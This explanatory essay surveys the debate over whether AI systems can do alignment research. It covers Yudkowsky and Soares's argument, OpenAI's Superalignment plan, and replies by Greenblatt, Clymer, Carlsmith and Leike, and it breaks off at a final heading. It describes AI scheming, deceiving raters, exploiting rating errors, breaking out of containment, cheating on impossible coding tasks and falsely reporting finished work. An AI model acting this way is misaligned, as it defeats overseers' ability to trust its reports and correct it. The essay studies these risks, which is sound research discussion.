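# Yudkowsky and Soares on why AI cannot do humanity's alignment homework

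## The plan to have AI solve alignment, and the case against it

Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend, reliably enough that it causes no catastrophe. A superintelligence is an AI much better than the best humans at almost every mental task. None exists yet, but several companies intend to build one, and nobody knows how to align it. Some of these companies plan to have AI systems do much of the alignment research. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that this cannot work, because an AI able to solve the problem would already be dangerous and people could not trust its answers.

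Yudkowsky co-founded the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has worked on the dangers of advanced AI since about 2001. Soares is MIRI's president. He and Yudkowsky wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which calls for a worldwide halt to any research that could lead to superintelligence.

The difficulty of alignment starts with how companies make AI systems. Engineers produce a language model's behaviour by running an optimisation procedure over trillions of words, rather than writing it line by line, as Kraus explains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), a review of the book. The procedure adjusts billions of numbers that determine what the model does, but nobody can read them and tell what behaviour they encode. Developers therefore steer a model from the outside, largely by rewarding outputs that people judge to be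 good, and this works less well as the outputs get harder to judge.

### OpenAI's plan

In August 2022, Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu set out OpenAI's plan in *Our approach to alignment research*. They began with InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI had trained on human feedback. People preferred its answers to those of a model a hundred times larger. The extra training took less than 2% of the computing power used to train the original GPT-3, plus about 20,000 hours of human feedback.

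Feedback of this kind works only if people can tell good work from bad. Leike and colleagues expected people to struggle with this as models took on harder tasks, such as finding every flaw in a large codebase, so they also wanted to train models to help the human judges. In one experiment, a model wrote critical comments on its own summaries, and people who read the comments found 50% more flaws on average. The comments helped even with summaries that people had written to be plausible but wrong.

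The dispute is over the last part of the plan. OpenAI knew of no alignment method that would keep working however capable AI became, and thought finding one was probably very difficult. It chose the more modest goal of building and aligning a system that could do alignment research faster and better than humans, and letting that system look for the method. Human researchers would move from producing research to reviewing it, and eventually hand over almost all of the intellectual work.

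Leike and colleagues thought this was feasible for several reasons. They believed that evaluating alignment research is much easier than producing it. They thought an AI would need only human-level ability in the relevant fields, and that such a narrow system would be easier to align than a general one. They also considered language models good candidates, because these had learned a great deal about human values from the internet and did not pursue goals of their own. The point about goals has become less convincing. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, part of the book's online supplement, that by 2025 OpenAI had released ChatGPT "agents" that could work in a user's email.

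One of the limitations listed at the end of the 2022 document comes close to the objection Yudkowsky and Soares would later press. OpenAI conceded that even the weakest model able to contribute to this research might be too dangerous unless people had already aligned it well. In that case, OpenAI would get little help from its own systems. OpenAI treated this as a risk to watch for, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to happen.

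In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team to pursue the idea. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, led the team and announced it in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Their goal was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", an AI system that does alignment research with little human direction. OpenAI would then run it on vast amounts of computing power and use it to align superintelligence step by step. The host of the podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (AXRP, 2023) summarised the plan as building one trustworthy AI researcher and having it solve the rest.

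To make the first researcher trustworthy, the team planned to train it with help from other AI systems, search its behaviour and internal workings for problems, and then test the whole procedure by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether it caught them. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured and set a four-year deadline, which would have fallen in July 2027. It said the effort would succeed if it produced evidence and arguments that convinced the machine learning and safety communities.

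The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever left in May 2024, and Leike resigned two days after the news. OpenAI then told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*). Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received close to the promised 20%, and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. One of them said nobody had explained how to count the 20%, which could have meant a fifth in every year, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the real share at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

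Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions, but the sources' account fits Leike's public complaint of "struggling for compute". According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), OpenAI's position was that its other research teams would continue the work.

This history is weak evidence about the plan itself. The team published one relevant experiment, in which a less powerful model supervised a more powerful one, but lost support long before it had an automated researcher to test. The episode does show how such a plan can fare inside a company whose products need the same chips.

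Work on the idea continued after the team ended. Leike moved to OpenAI's rival Anthropic and went on to lead its Alignment Science team, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. Yudkowsky and Soares write in the book's supplement that Anthropic now seems to have made using AIs to solve the problem a central part of its strategy. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute also still take the approach seriously. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Marie_DB and colleagues (2026) accept that AI research agents may help to align superintelligence, though, as the title indicates, they think automating the work is harder than readers may assume.

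### How Yudkowsky and Soares answered it

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), the text people most often associate with Yudkowsky's pessimism, came out two months before OpenAI's plan, so it cannot be a reply to that plan. It lists 43 points about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI with the broad abilities of a human. Yudkowsky argues that a cautious company gains little by building only a weak, safe system, because another developer will build a dangerous one soon afterwards. Yudkowsky thinks someone therefore has to use AI for a "pivotal act", an action large enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. The stock example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on, which Yudkowsky does not recommend and uses only to show how much power the act would take. Yudkowsky claims that a passively safe AI, meaning one too weak to do serious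 damage whatever its goals, could not do anything of the kind, and that humans could not vet the plan of an AI that could.

None of the 43 points mentions giving alignment research to an AI, so applying them to OpenAI's plan is an inference. It is a natural one because a working method for aligning superintelligence, like a pivotal act, would change the world and is something nobody can currently produce. But Yudkowsky thinks a pivotal act needs a powerful AI partly because rival developers would resist it, and solving a research problem does not require overcoming such resistance. The claim that alignment research needs a dangerous AI therefore requires a separate argument.

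Yudkowsky also complained in *AGI Ruin* that nobody had a written plan for surviving AGI. When OpenAI published one, he and Soares strongly supported the decision to publish, because a written plan forces a company to put its crucial assumptions in one place, where people can find the inconsistencies. Their colleague Rob Bensinger wrote up their response in *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers* (December 2022), which challenged Anthropic and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, to publish their plans too. Yudkowsky's impression was that neither had a plan. Soares guessed that individuals at both had pieces of a plan but had not agreed on a whole one.

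They said only that they disagreed with the content of OpenAI's plan, which they described as a variant of "use relatively unaligned AI to align AI". They deliberately withheld their reasons and asked readers to write their own criticisms first, hoping this would make theirs unnecessary.

Soares gave a reason in early 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sent him a draft of a post about the company's approach to AGI. One sentence in the draft referred to the 2022 plan, and Soares commented that this "basically doesn't work unless the early systems are already very aligned". Altman's published post does not contain the sentence, but Soares's impression was that Altman had trimmed and reworded the draft to accommodate more points of view without engaging much with the arguments. OpenAI still announced the Superalignment team a few months later. Yudkowsky also raised the matter directly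 with Leike that year.

Soares's short remark contains most of the later case against the plan. Unless the first AI to do alignment research is itself aligned, there is no reason to expect its research to serve the people who asked for it, and aligning that AI would already require solving the hard part of the problem.

The 2025 book discusses the plan at length in a chapter called "An Alchemy, Not a Science". The book's *Resources for Chapter 11* lists whether people can simply direct AI to solve the problem as one of the chapter's questions. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish limited help from what they call strong superalignment, in which an AI solves the alignment problem itself. They accept that AI could give some limited help, such as with interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, although Kraus quotes their caveat that seeing a problem is different from being able to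 fix it. They argue that an AI capable of strong superalignment would be too smart and too dangerous to trust.

In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares expand on this by arguing that the solutions discussed by people working directly on alignment tend to require a far deeper understanding of intelligence than anyone has. Seventy years of human effort have produced only a little of that understanding. They think an AI that could supply the rest would also be capable of strategy and deception. They add what they call a secondary argument, that humans cannot tell which proposed solutions are right.

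### What they do not claim

In the book's *Resources for Chapter 10*, Yudkowsky and Soares define aligning a superintelligence as getting useful work from it reliably and without a catastrophe. They do not demand perfection or claim that alignment is impossible, though readers sometimes think they do. In *AGI Ruin* Yudkowsky sets the bar lower still, asking for a significant chance that anyone survives rather than for mathematical proof or an AI that shares human values exactly. Yudkowsky would accept an AGI that performed a pivotal task with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people.

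Yudkowsky also thinks the problem has a solution, perhaps a simple one. In his view, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, and researchers could work out the solution themselves if they had a century and unlimited retries. But he thinks a failure with a sufficiently powerful system would kill everyone, so people have to succeed on their first attempt with such a system.

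Yudkowsky and Soares can accept that some AI could write the textbook, but they doubt that anyone could get an honest copy out of an AI that nobody has yet aligned. The low bar helps the plan's defenders somewhat, because an automated researcher would need to do honest work and refrain from killing people, but would not need admirable values. Kraus finds it hard to rule out that near-future systems will meet that bar and be capable enough to produce useful ideas.

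### The argument in numbered form

Put together, the case runs as follows.

1. Solving alignment takes an AI beyond the best human researchers. OpenAI's plan assumed otherwise: that human-level ability would do, with enough computing power behind it.
2. Such an AI is dangerous unless it is already aligned. It might, for instance, be scheming, which means behaving well in order to be trusted while pursuing other goals.
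3. Humans cannot check its answer well enough to do without trust. OpenAI bet on the opposite, that checking alignment research is much easier than producing it.

Therefore the plan needs, at the outset, the solution it sets out to produce.

The conclusion depends on all three premises. If a weaker AI could solve alignment, a company could use one that is passively safe. If a very capable AI were harmless by default, asking it would carry little risk. If people could reliably check the answer, they could keep a dangerous AI under guard and use only the work that passed.

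The argument also treats solving alignment as one job for one system, whereas OpenAI planned to proceed iteratively, with each AI helping to align a somewhat more capable successor. Leike, quoted in Transformer, still defends safeguards that develop "incrementally with our models". Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI weak enough to test safely operates in a different regime from one that could kill everyone, so methods that work on the first may fail on the second. Kraus objects that they never make clear why the two regimes should be so sharply divided.

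## How capable an AI must be to solve alignment, and whether it is dangerous by then

Yudkowsky and Soares make their main argument against the plan to have AI solve alignment on pages 188 to 192 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that AI could give limited help with interpretability, which they call weak superalignment, but deny that this is a plan for aligning anything. In *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence* (2025), a critical review of the book, Peter McCluskey quotes their analogy that learning what goes on inside atoms does not tell anyone how to build a nuclear reactor that won't melt down.

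On page 190, Yudkowsky and Soares object to strong superalignment, in which AI does the alignment work itself, because an AI able to do this work "would itself be too smart, too dangerous, and would not be trustworthy". They add that a merely human-level AI, if honest, would tell its makers the same thing, because it could not solve the problem either. The work needs an AI "smart enough to exceed humanity's geniuses", and they argue that people should neither build nor trust such an AI until they have solved alignment. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, quotes and disputes this objection in his essay *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025).

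Many levels of capability lie between helping with interpretability and solving all of alignment. OpenAI, for instance, wanted to use a very large number of roughly human-level AIs as researchers, with people reviewing their work. Clymer accepts that thousands of such AIs might together be smarter than any genius, but asks why a thousand copies of a trustworthy researcher would suddenly want to take over.

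Yudkowsky and Soares argue that human-level ability is not enough to solve alignment, mostly because people have been slow to understand intelligence. McCluskey doubts that they are judging progress by the right research. The economist Robin Hanson once asked a few veteran AI researchers how far their fields had come in twenty years. They said 5% to 10% of the way, which implied at least another century of work. Neural network researchers, who mostly went to a different conference, were already making faster progress and later bypassed most of that work.

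McCluskey is about 75% confident that people already have the ideas they need to reach moderately superhuman AI safely, and mainly lack the evidence to tell which ideas are right. In that case, an AI could help by predicting how different approaches would turn out. This might require a superhuman ability to weigh evidence, but little ability or desire to act. McCluskey admits that neither side can offer much more than intuitions about what the work requires.

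Yudkowsky's own view also suggests that human-level AI might help. Yudkowsky thinks human researchers could solve alignment if they had a century and unlimited retries, and AIs that match good researchers but think faster could do part of that century's work. Clymer imagines 10,000 copies of the most competent and trustworthy researchers running at ten times human speed, or a million years of research labour per decade. If each result depends on the one before, the extra copies help much less, and a century of thought still takes ten years. Clymer acknowledges this problem and suggests that the AIs could gain time by arranging a short pause. The AIs could not provide the retries, because Yudkowsky thinks a failure with a powerful enough system leaves nobody to try again.

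### Pivotal acts and weak systems

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* gives an older and more general version of the argument. People often propose to keep AI safe by using it for only one kind of task. Yudkowsky usually answers that either the task requires powerful thinking that is not passively safe, or doing it would not stop another company from destroying the world six months later. He has called this the "safe-but-useless" tradeoff, because a system can be passively safe, as a sponge is, without protecting anyone.

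A "pivotal weak act", a pivotal act that a passively safe AI could perform, would avoid the tradeoff, but Yudkowsky argues that none exists. If a pivotal act took so little power, people could do it today without AI. They want AI's help because they cannot work out how to do it themselves, so they are asking for a system that can think of things they cannot.

Yudkowsky adds that nobody can confine such an ability to approved uses. Just as a system that has learned to drive red cars can also drive blue ones, an AI that solves the problems people give it can also solve problems they don't want it to solve.

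This reasoning is weaker for alignment research than for burning GPUs. People may fail to finish research because they have too few good researchers and too little time, and copying a human-level AI would ease both shortages without creating a mind more capable than a human's.

Paul Christiano, who had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (June 2022). He expected AI to become useful for alignment research well before it became catastrophically dangerous, first by suggesting ideas and finding problems with them. He thought that by the time AI could double the pace of AI research, it could also greatly speed up alignment research. He also rejected the idea that one AI has to perform a single decisive act, arguing that aligned AIs could lower the risk by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the danger convincingly,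 and taking up opportunities that an unaligned AI would otherwise use to grow.

### Smart enough to solve alignment, too weak to rebel

Joe Rogero defends the MIRI side in *Against Muddling Through* (2025), a series of essays against plans that rely on AIs to do most of the alignment work. In one essay, he argues that companies will not get an AI that is smart enough to solve alignment but too weak to rebel. He considers AIs that outdo the best human experts in AI research and most other research done on computers. He thinks such AIs, running fast and in huge numbers, might be able to take over the world with those abilities alone.

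Such AIs would probably also notice that their goals differ from their developers' goals. Human instructions are full of conflicts and trade-offs, and an AI that is good at resolving these would probably be good at resolving its own competing drives. An automated alignment researcher would spend the equivalent of years studying what motivates AIs, and Rogero expects it to wonder why it should help.

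Even if some level of ability were both safe and enough to solve alignment, Rogero thinks developers lack the tools to aim for it that precisely, and that the leading companies would go straight past it. *The Problem*, MIRI's summary of its case, gives a precedent from the board game Go, where AI went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best within a year.

Rogero's main opponent in the series is Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research. Greenblatt concedes that AIs too weak to rebel could not do all safety research, although he thinks people could get plenty of useful work out of them with safeguards in place. He also concedes that AIs able to do all of it could, almost by definition, take over if they were misaligned, but he disagrees with Rogero about whether they would be misaligned. He hopes to align AIs that are only just capable enough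 to replace human safety researchers, which he expects to be much easier than aligning a superintelligence directly, and then let those AIs align their successors.

Rogero replies that the plan assumes the AI will have misaligned goals, since anyone who could build a powerful AI without them would not need an AI to solve alignment. Soares made a similar point to Altman, that the early systems would have to be "already very aligned". Greenblatt answers that a method can work on an AI slightly better than top human experts even if it would fail on a vastly smarter one.

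Rogero and Greenblatt also mean different things by alignment. Rogero means that an AI fully shares human values and would still share them after long reflection. Greenblatt asks only that it reliably pursue the aims its developers intended while it does safety research. Yudkowsky and Soares ask for useful work without a catastrophe, which is closer to Greenblatt's standard. Rogero therefore cannot rule the plan out just because early AIs will fall short of his higher standard. His better argument is that an AI that shares most of its developers' aims might still get more of what it wants by seizing power.

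Greenblatt himself estimates a substantial risk. In a rough model, he gave AIs at this level a 40% chance of scheming by default. He then assumed that a company devotes 5% of its resources to preventing takeover. He estimated that the handover to AI would fail about 70% of the time if the company used those resources as he expects, and about 25% of the time if it used them well. If the handover succeeds, he gave the AIs roughly an 80% chance of keeping their successors aligned.

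Multiplying these figures gives the whole plan a 24% chance of success with the spending he expects and 60% with good spending. Greenblatt called the model crude, and later thought one of the inputs behind the 70% was too pessimistic. He also expected the real odds to be somewhat better, partly because companies could slow down or try other plans. Even so, his numbers show that a person can reject Yudkowsky and Soares's argument and still think the plan will probably fail.

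### Each generation aligns the next

Clymer starts from a less capable AI than Greenblatt does. In Clymer's proposal, developers train agents on machine learning research tasks that would take a human expert about 12 months. Clymer thinks people can still check that the agents follow instructions on these tasks. The developers then ask the agents to build a system that people can trust with 24-month tasks. That system builds one that people can trust in other fields, such as leadership and diplomacy, and the process continues.

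For this to work, building a trustworthy 24-month agent must be a 12-month task, and the weaker agents need a way to supervise the stronger one. Clymer suggests that many 12-month agents could jointly score the work of one 24-month agent, and that they could also train it on hard forecasting questions from the past while withholding the answers.

Yudkowsky and Soares fear that an AI trained in tightly limited settings will behave differently once it gains new powers. In Clymer's scheme, an agent could go wrong only by disobeying on a task similar to those it trained on, and no generation has to align anything much smarter than itself. Clymer calls this a "basin of instruction following", because agents that follow instructions fairly well build successors that follow them better. He considers it uncertain whether early agents will scheme by default.

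The commenter Vaniver replied that Clymer's first step assumed a solution to alignment, since agents that people can trust with a year of research do not exist and making them trustworthy is the problem. Clymer answered that people must align some AI at some point, but that it need not be much smarter than they are or do much more work than they can evaluate. Vaniver warned against mistaking a system that is not yet dangerous for one that is aligned.

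They also disagreed about current models. Vaniver pointed to experiments from 2025 in which models took covert actions. Training against this behaviour reduced it but did not eliminate it. Clymer thought the behaviour was too rare to count as scheming in the usual sense. One of the researchers behind the experiments agreed that current models do not scheme consistently, but thought some cases were unambiguous.

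Vaniver also doubted that solving one alignment problem prepares an AI for the next. A technique that stops a model from making things up does little to stop it from flattering its users. Computer security is similar. Engineers keep patching holes, but new features bring new ones, so programs never become free of them.

Vaniver is right that Clymer's scheme does not supply the first trustworthy agent. But Clymer has made the starting problem smaller, because he needs only an agent that does a year of research honestly, and that agent can be much less capable than an AI that exceeds humanity's geniuses. Whether this makes the problem easy enough depends partly on how general the agent has to be. Another commenter thought that an agent that could run a year-long research project would probably be a general reasoner, and that a general reasoner can ask itself why it is doing the work.

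### How alignment could survive many steps

Vaniver also suggested a calculation. Suppose the first agent is aligned, and alignment survives each step from one generation to the next with probability 0.98. Alignment then survives 10 steps with probability 0.98¹⁰, or 0.82, and 50 steps with probability 0.36. If the probability per step is 0.999, alignment survives 50 steps with probability 0.95.

Including Vaniver's point about the first agent means multiplying the result by the chance that this agent is aligned. If that chance is one half, the system after 50 generations has only a 0.48 chance of being aligned, even if each step has a 0.999 chance of preserving alignment.

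The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, so success at one step does not change the odds at the next. This is probably false. For example, every generation might use the same recipe, and that recipe might have a 98% chance of working at every level and otherwise fail at the first step. In that case, 50 steps are no riskier than one. Later generations might also repair earlier mistakes, or the mistakes might accumulate. The table also assumes that the first agent is aligned, and its numbers are invented because nobody has measured these probabilities.

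| Assumption about each step | Aligned after 10 steps | Aligned after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment survives with probability 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| Alignment survives with probability 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Alignment survives with probability 0.98, and a misaligned generation has a 20% chance of an aligned successor | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| The chance of failure starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points per step | 0.95 | 0.27 |

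A modest chance of repairing a failure makes a long chain of AI generations far safer. But someone has to notice the failure while they can still act on it. A scheming generation would try to prevent that, and a catastrophe would end the process.

Clymer argues that the risk per step should stay low because more capable AIs also put more labour into supervising their successors. Yudkowsky gives a reason to expect it to rise. In *AGI Ruin* he guesses that about half of the alignment problems of superintelligence will appear only after AIs start deceiving their developers by appearing more aligned than they are. If so, a good safety record in the early generations is weak evidence that later ones will be safe.

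### Evidence from mathematics

In 2026 AI systems solved research problems that had defeated the best human specialists. In August OpenAI released solutions to ten major open mathematics problems, which an internal version of its model Astra had found. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that OpenAI put the cost of finding them at roughly $2,000, and he notes that this excludes failed attempts and the cost of developing the model.

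Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI's mathematicians solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September by proving that the equations for moving fluids can break down. Kakaes writes in *Transformation*, Quanta's newsletter on mathematics and AI, that the mathematicians directed 10,000 autonomous AI agents in the work. People dispute who deserves the credit, but nobody disputes that AI did much of the work, and no catastrophe followed.

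These results count against a simple reading of page 190. An AI can evidently surpass humanity's geniuses at a hard research problem without taking over the world. So even if alignment requires an AI better than the best human researchers, such an AI would not necessarily be dangerous. The Navier–Stokes result also somewhat supports OpenAI's bet on computing power, since a very large number of agents working together solved a problem that human experts had long failed to solve.

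The agents' work on fluids does not refute a more careful reading of the argument. Yudkowsky and Soares expect alignment to require a deep understanding of intelligence, and an AI that understands minds well enough to redesign them is a more obvious threat than one that understands fluids. The agents also had a precisely stated problem, and a computer can check a finished proof. The lack of a catastrophe does not show that these systems are aligned, because they may be unable to take over. Yudkowsky never claimed that weak systems would kill anyone.

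Some of the year's other evidence favours Yudkowsky and Soares. Mowshowitz judges AI to be superhuman at coding, hacking and advanced mathematics, though not yet superintelligent. Hacking would help an AI escape its developers' control, so this fits Yudkowsky's claim that abilities spread to tasks people would rather AI could not do. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that sceptics twenty years ago named the signs that would make them panic, including AI agents breaking out of containment and AI solving Millennium Prize problems. He writes that these prophecies have come true.

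Progress was also fast. When OpenAI released the ten solutions in August, one of its researchers regretted that they did not yet include a Millennium Prize problem. The Navier–Stokes result came within weeks. If AI improves as quickly at alignment research, there may be little time when AIs are good enough to help but still too weak to be dangerous.

AI agents have already done some alignment research. Anthropic had agents work on alignment post-training, a late stage of training that developers use to reduce failures such as deception and flattery. The agents improved models' scores on safety benchmarks without reducing their capabilities, and their best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. The method also worked on a model 4.5 times larger. Clymer's scheme needs this kind of transfer on a larger scale. These results are good evidence that AI can help with more than interpretability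 before it becomes catastrophically dangerous.

It is much weaker evidence that AI can find a method that would work on a superintelligence, because the agents were reducing known failures that researchers could already measure. In his blog post *Alignment is not solved*, Leike calls automated alignment research a "hard fuzzy task" and reports little progress on such tasks, despite focused work on them for much of 2025. He does not think this necessarily prevents companies from automating alignment research.

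## Whether humans can check alignment research done by an AI

Leike calls a task "fuzzy" when there is no clear way to score the result. Such tasks bear on the argument's third premise, that people cannot check an AI's alignment research well enough to rely on it without having to trust the AI. Yudkowsky and Soares treat this as a secondary argument, but it matters a great deal to OpenAI's plan, which relies on humans to review the AI's work.

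### Why Yudkowsky expects checking to fail

In several items of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that human ratings do not reliably measure whether an AI's output was aligned. Developers who train an AI on ratings want good work, but a rating only records what someone thought of the work. People make systematic errors, so an AI that learns to score as highly as possible also learns to exploit those errors. It could also raise its score by deceiving the raters or taking over the rating process.

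He also doubts that people can judge an output by inspecting it. An AI that is smarter than people in some field will consider options they never think of, and its plans take effect in a world that nobody fully understands. He compares this to showing someone from the thirteenth century a correct and complete design for an air conditioner. They still wouldn't understand why cold air comes out. If people can follow every effect of an AI's plan, he argues, the AI must be much weaker than they are in that field. An AI that understands its situation can also choose outputs that deceive people, including about how smart it is.

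Yudkowsky was writing about plans for a pivotal act. A research paper is less dangerous than a plan in motion because readers can spend months studying it before anyone acts. But anyone who builds an AI by following the paper faces the same difficulty of predicting how a system smarter than they are will behave.

In interviews in 2023, Yudkowsky applied this reasoning to alignment research, which he called "the nightmare application for alignment". The work requires an AI to think about AI design, human psychology, game theory and computer security, all of which would help it defeat its developers. He would rather give an AI a narrower problem, such as nanotechnology. Like Soares, he thought the AI would have to be aligned already for its answer to be useful.

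Yudkowsky thinks alignment is unusually hard to check. If an AI predicts how a protein folds, scientists can test the prediction with crystallography. They can't do the same with a claim that a method will work on a superintelligence. In his scenario, an AI correctly predicts how a new system will behave while that system is still weak. The developers then make the system more powerful, until their safety depends on its alignment, and it kills them. He compared the developers to an investor who sees a toy model of a trading strategy and has only the seller's word that the real strategy works the same way.

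One interviewer suggested publishing the AI's proposal and letting everyone look for flaws. Yudkowsky replied that the field already worked this way and had mostly failed to make progress for twenty years. He said people had spent a decade arguing over whether to believe him or Christiano and still couldn't tell who was right, even though both were human and honest. The interviewer thought people could have told if each had offered a concrete method with code. Yudkowsky answered that people can't tell from code what a system will do once it becomes dangerously smart.

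The long dispute with Christiano is good evidence that people are bad at judging forecasts about superintelligence. It is weaker evidence about how well they judge research that they can test by experiment, and Yudkowsky himself made an exception for some of that research. He proposed offering billions of dollars in prizes for interpretability because people can verify that a result in that field is good.

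### Research that is wrong but convincing

An AI might deliberately mislead its reviewers, or it might make errors that neither it nor the reviewers can see. Yudkowsky's examples mostly involve deception. Bowkis and colleagues expect serious errors to get past reviewers even if the AI isn't scheming.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people can judge some fuzzy tasks well, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. But they think alignment research includes many tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Researchers cannot directly measure whether a powerful AI is aligned by putting it where it could do serious harm and watching what it does. They instead run honesty tests, or experiments on weaker models, and then have to judge how much they can infer from the results about the AI they care about.

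If developers train an AI to do alignment research by rewarding it when reviewers approve of its work, the training discourages the mistakes reviewers catch but not the ones they miss. The errors that remain are the hardest to find, even if the AI has no intention to deceive.

An AI's mistakes may also be unlike a human's. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer may not think to check for it. Other clues could be subtler, since models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from details that people overlook.

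Adding more AI researchers may not help much, because copies of one model share their training and tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that five safety tests each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If the tests are independent, all five miss it with probability 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. But if there is a 5% chance that all five rest on the same false assumption and therefore miss the flaw, the chance of missing it is at least 1 in 20. A reviewer could find nothing wrong with any single test and still be far too confident in the combined result.

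Current models already produce misleading work. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of samples. Impossible tasks are an extreme case, so these rates are weak evidence of how often models cheat in ordinary research. But in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Greenblatt reports that models in everyday use also oversell their work, leave out problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't. He sees this mostly on large or difficult tasks and on tasks that a program can't easily check, and much alignment research is like that.

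Bowkis and colleagues say many of these errors are still relatively easy to catch, but they expect this to change as people give AIs work that is harder to verify.

### Judging the work and judging the worker

Leike took a more hopeful view when he spoke to AXRP in 2023. He thought that judging alignment research, though not easy, was much easier than producing it, because a reader can recognise a good idea in a paper without being able to come up with it. He saw the disagreement among experts as a sign that the problem is hard and the field is young and short of evidence.

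Leike wanted AI assistants to help people find flaws, and he described a way to test whether the assistants report what they can detect. Researchers plant a subtle flaw in a piece of work. They train a model to tell the flawed version from the original, which shows how well it can detect the flaw. They also ask the model to criticise the flawed version, and they count how often it mentions the flaw. If it detects many more flaws than it mentions, people cannot rely on its criticism. The test doesn't need experts to agree on what good work looks like, because the researchers know which version they damaged.

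AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, worried that training could instead produce criticism that merely sounds good, and that people would then use it to train even more persuasive critics. Leike agreed that this was a valid concern and wanted to measure the effect with the deliberately misaligned models that his team planned to train. Such experiments can show how well a check catches flaws that people or AIs think to plant, but not how well it catches a kind of flaw that nobody has imagined.

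Leike also described a small experiment in which people who couldn't program tried to find faults in code with an AI's help, but didn't know what questions to ask. Human experts may one day have the same problem checking research by a much more capable AI, although OpenAI's plan begins with an AI at roughly their own level.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, argued in a 2025 essay that people usually judge a piece of work by how it was produced as well as by its content. A reader who can't follow a textbook on string theory may trust it because physics professors wrote it. Researchers usually have good reason to believe that a colleague is trying to do good work. They have less evidence of this about an AI, so they must either examine its output more closely or learn more about the AI. For example, they could look at its internal workings or study how its behaviour on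 tasks they can check carries over to tasks they can't.

Carlsmith also points out that anyone who thinks humans could solve alignment by themselves must think that humans can recognise a solution. Yudkowsky believes people could solve alignment in a century with unlimited retries, but he can still consistently deny that they would recognise the right method just by reading about it. With retries, they would recognise it largely by trying methods and seeing which ones failed.

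How well people can judge research also depends on its type. In some research, success means improving a number, such as a model's error rate. Experimental science is less clear-cut, but people can test predictions, and Carlsmith thinks humanity has a good record of judging it. He is much less confident that people can judge what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, where they can only think and argue.

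Alignment research includes all of these. Carlsmith would automate the experimental part first, then use a huge amount of that automated research to improve the tools for judging conceptual work. He is cautiously optimistic that developers can build a safe AI as good as the top human alignment researchers without major conceptual advances that they can't test. However, he accepts that judging from many experiments whether a system is safe is partly conceptual work. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about errors at this step.

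### What a proof offers that a safety claim does not

Mathematicians can already accept a proof from an author they don't trust. The author writes it in a formal language, and a program confirms that every step follows from earlier ones. Readers still have to trust the program and check that the theorem means what they think it means, but the author's motives don't matter. People could therefore accept an AI's proof in 2026 without knowing whether the AI was aligned.

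Nobody knows how to state a theorem that would show a training method will keep a smarter AI safe. The theorem would have to define what counts as safe and describe both the AI and the world it acts in. When an interviewer suggested asking an AI for such a proof, Yudkowsky said that anyone who could state the theorem would already be 99.99% of the way to solving alignment. If the AI also supplied the theorem, people would have to trust its explanation of what the theorem meant. Leike hoped that automated researchers might eventually find a learning algorithm with theoretical guarantees, but he didn't know whether this was possible.

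Most sciences manage without proofs because researchers can test their ideas and correct their mistakes. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiments and Einstein's special relativity led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on correcting mistakes this way, because they might discover an error only after releasing a dangerous AI.

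A member of the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute develops this point in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*. The most direct test of an alignment method would be to build a superintelligence with it and see what happens. Safer tests are less direct, so researchers learn less from them, just as they learn less about a drug from a petri dish than from giving it to patients. Researchers who try to make AI more capable have less of this problem, since a bad idea eventually shows up in a model's benchmark scores. Automation could therefore speed up their work more than it speeds up alignment research.

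If AI changes gradually, so that each generation is close in ability to the last, as in Clymer's scheme, tests on one generation reveal a lot about the next. They reveal much less if Yudkowsky is right that some problems appear only late.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

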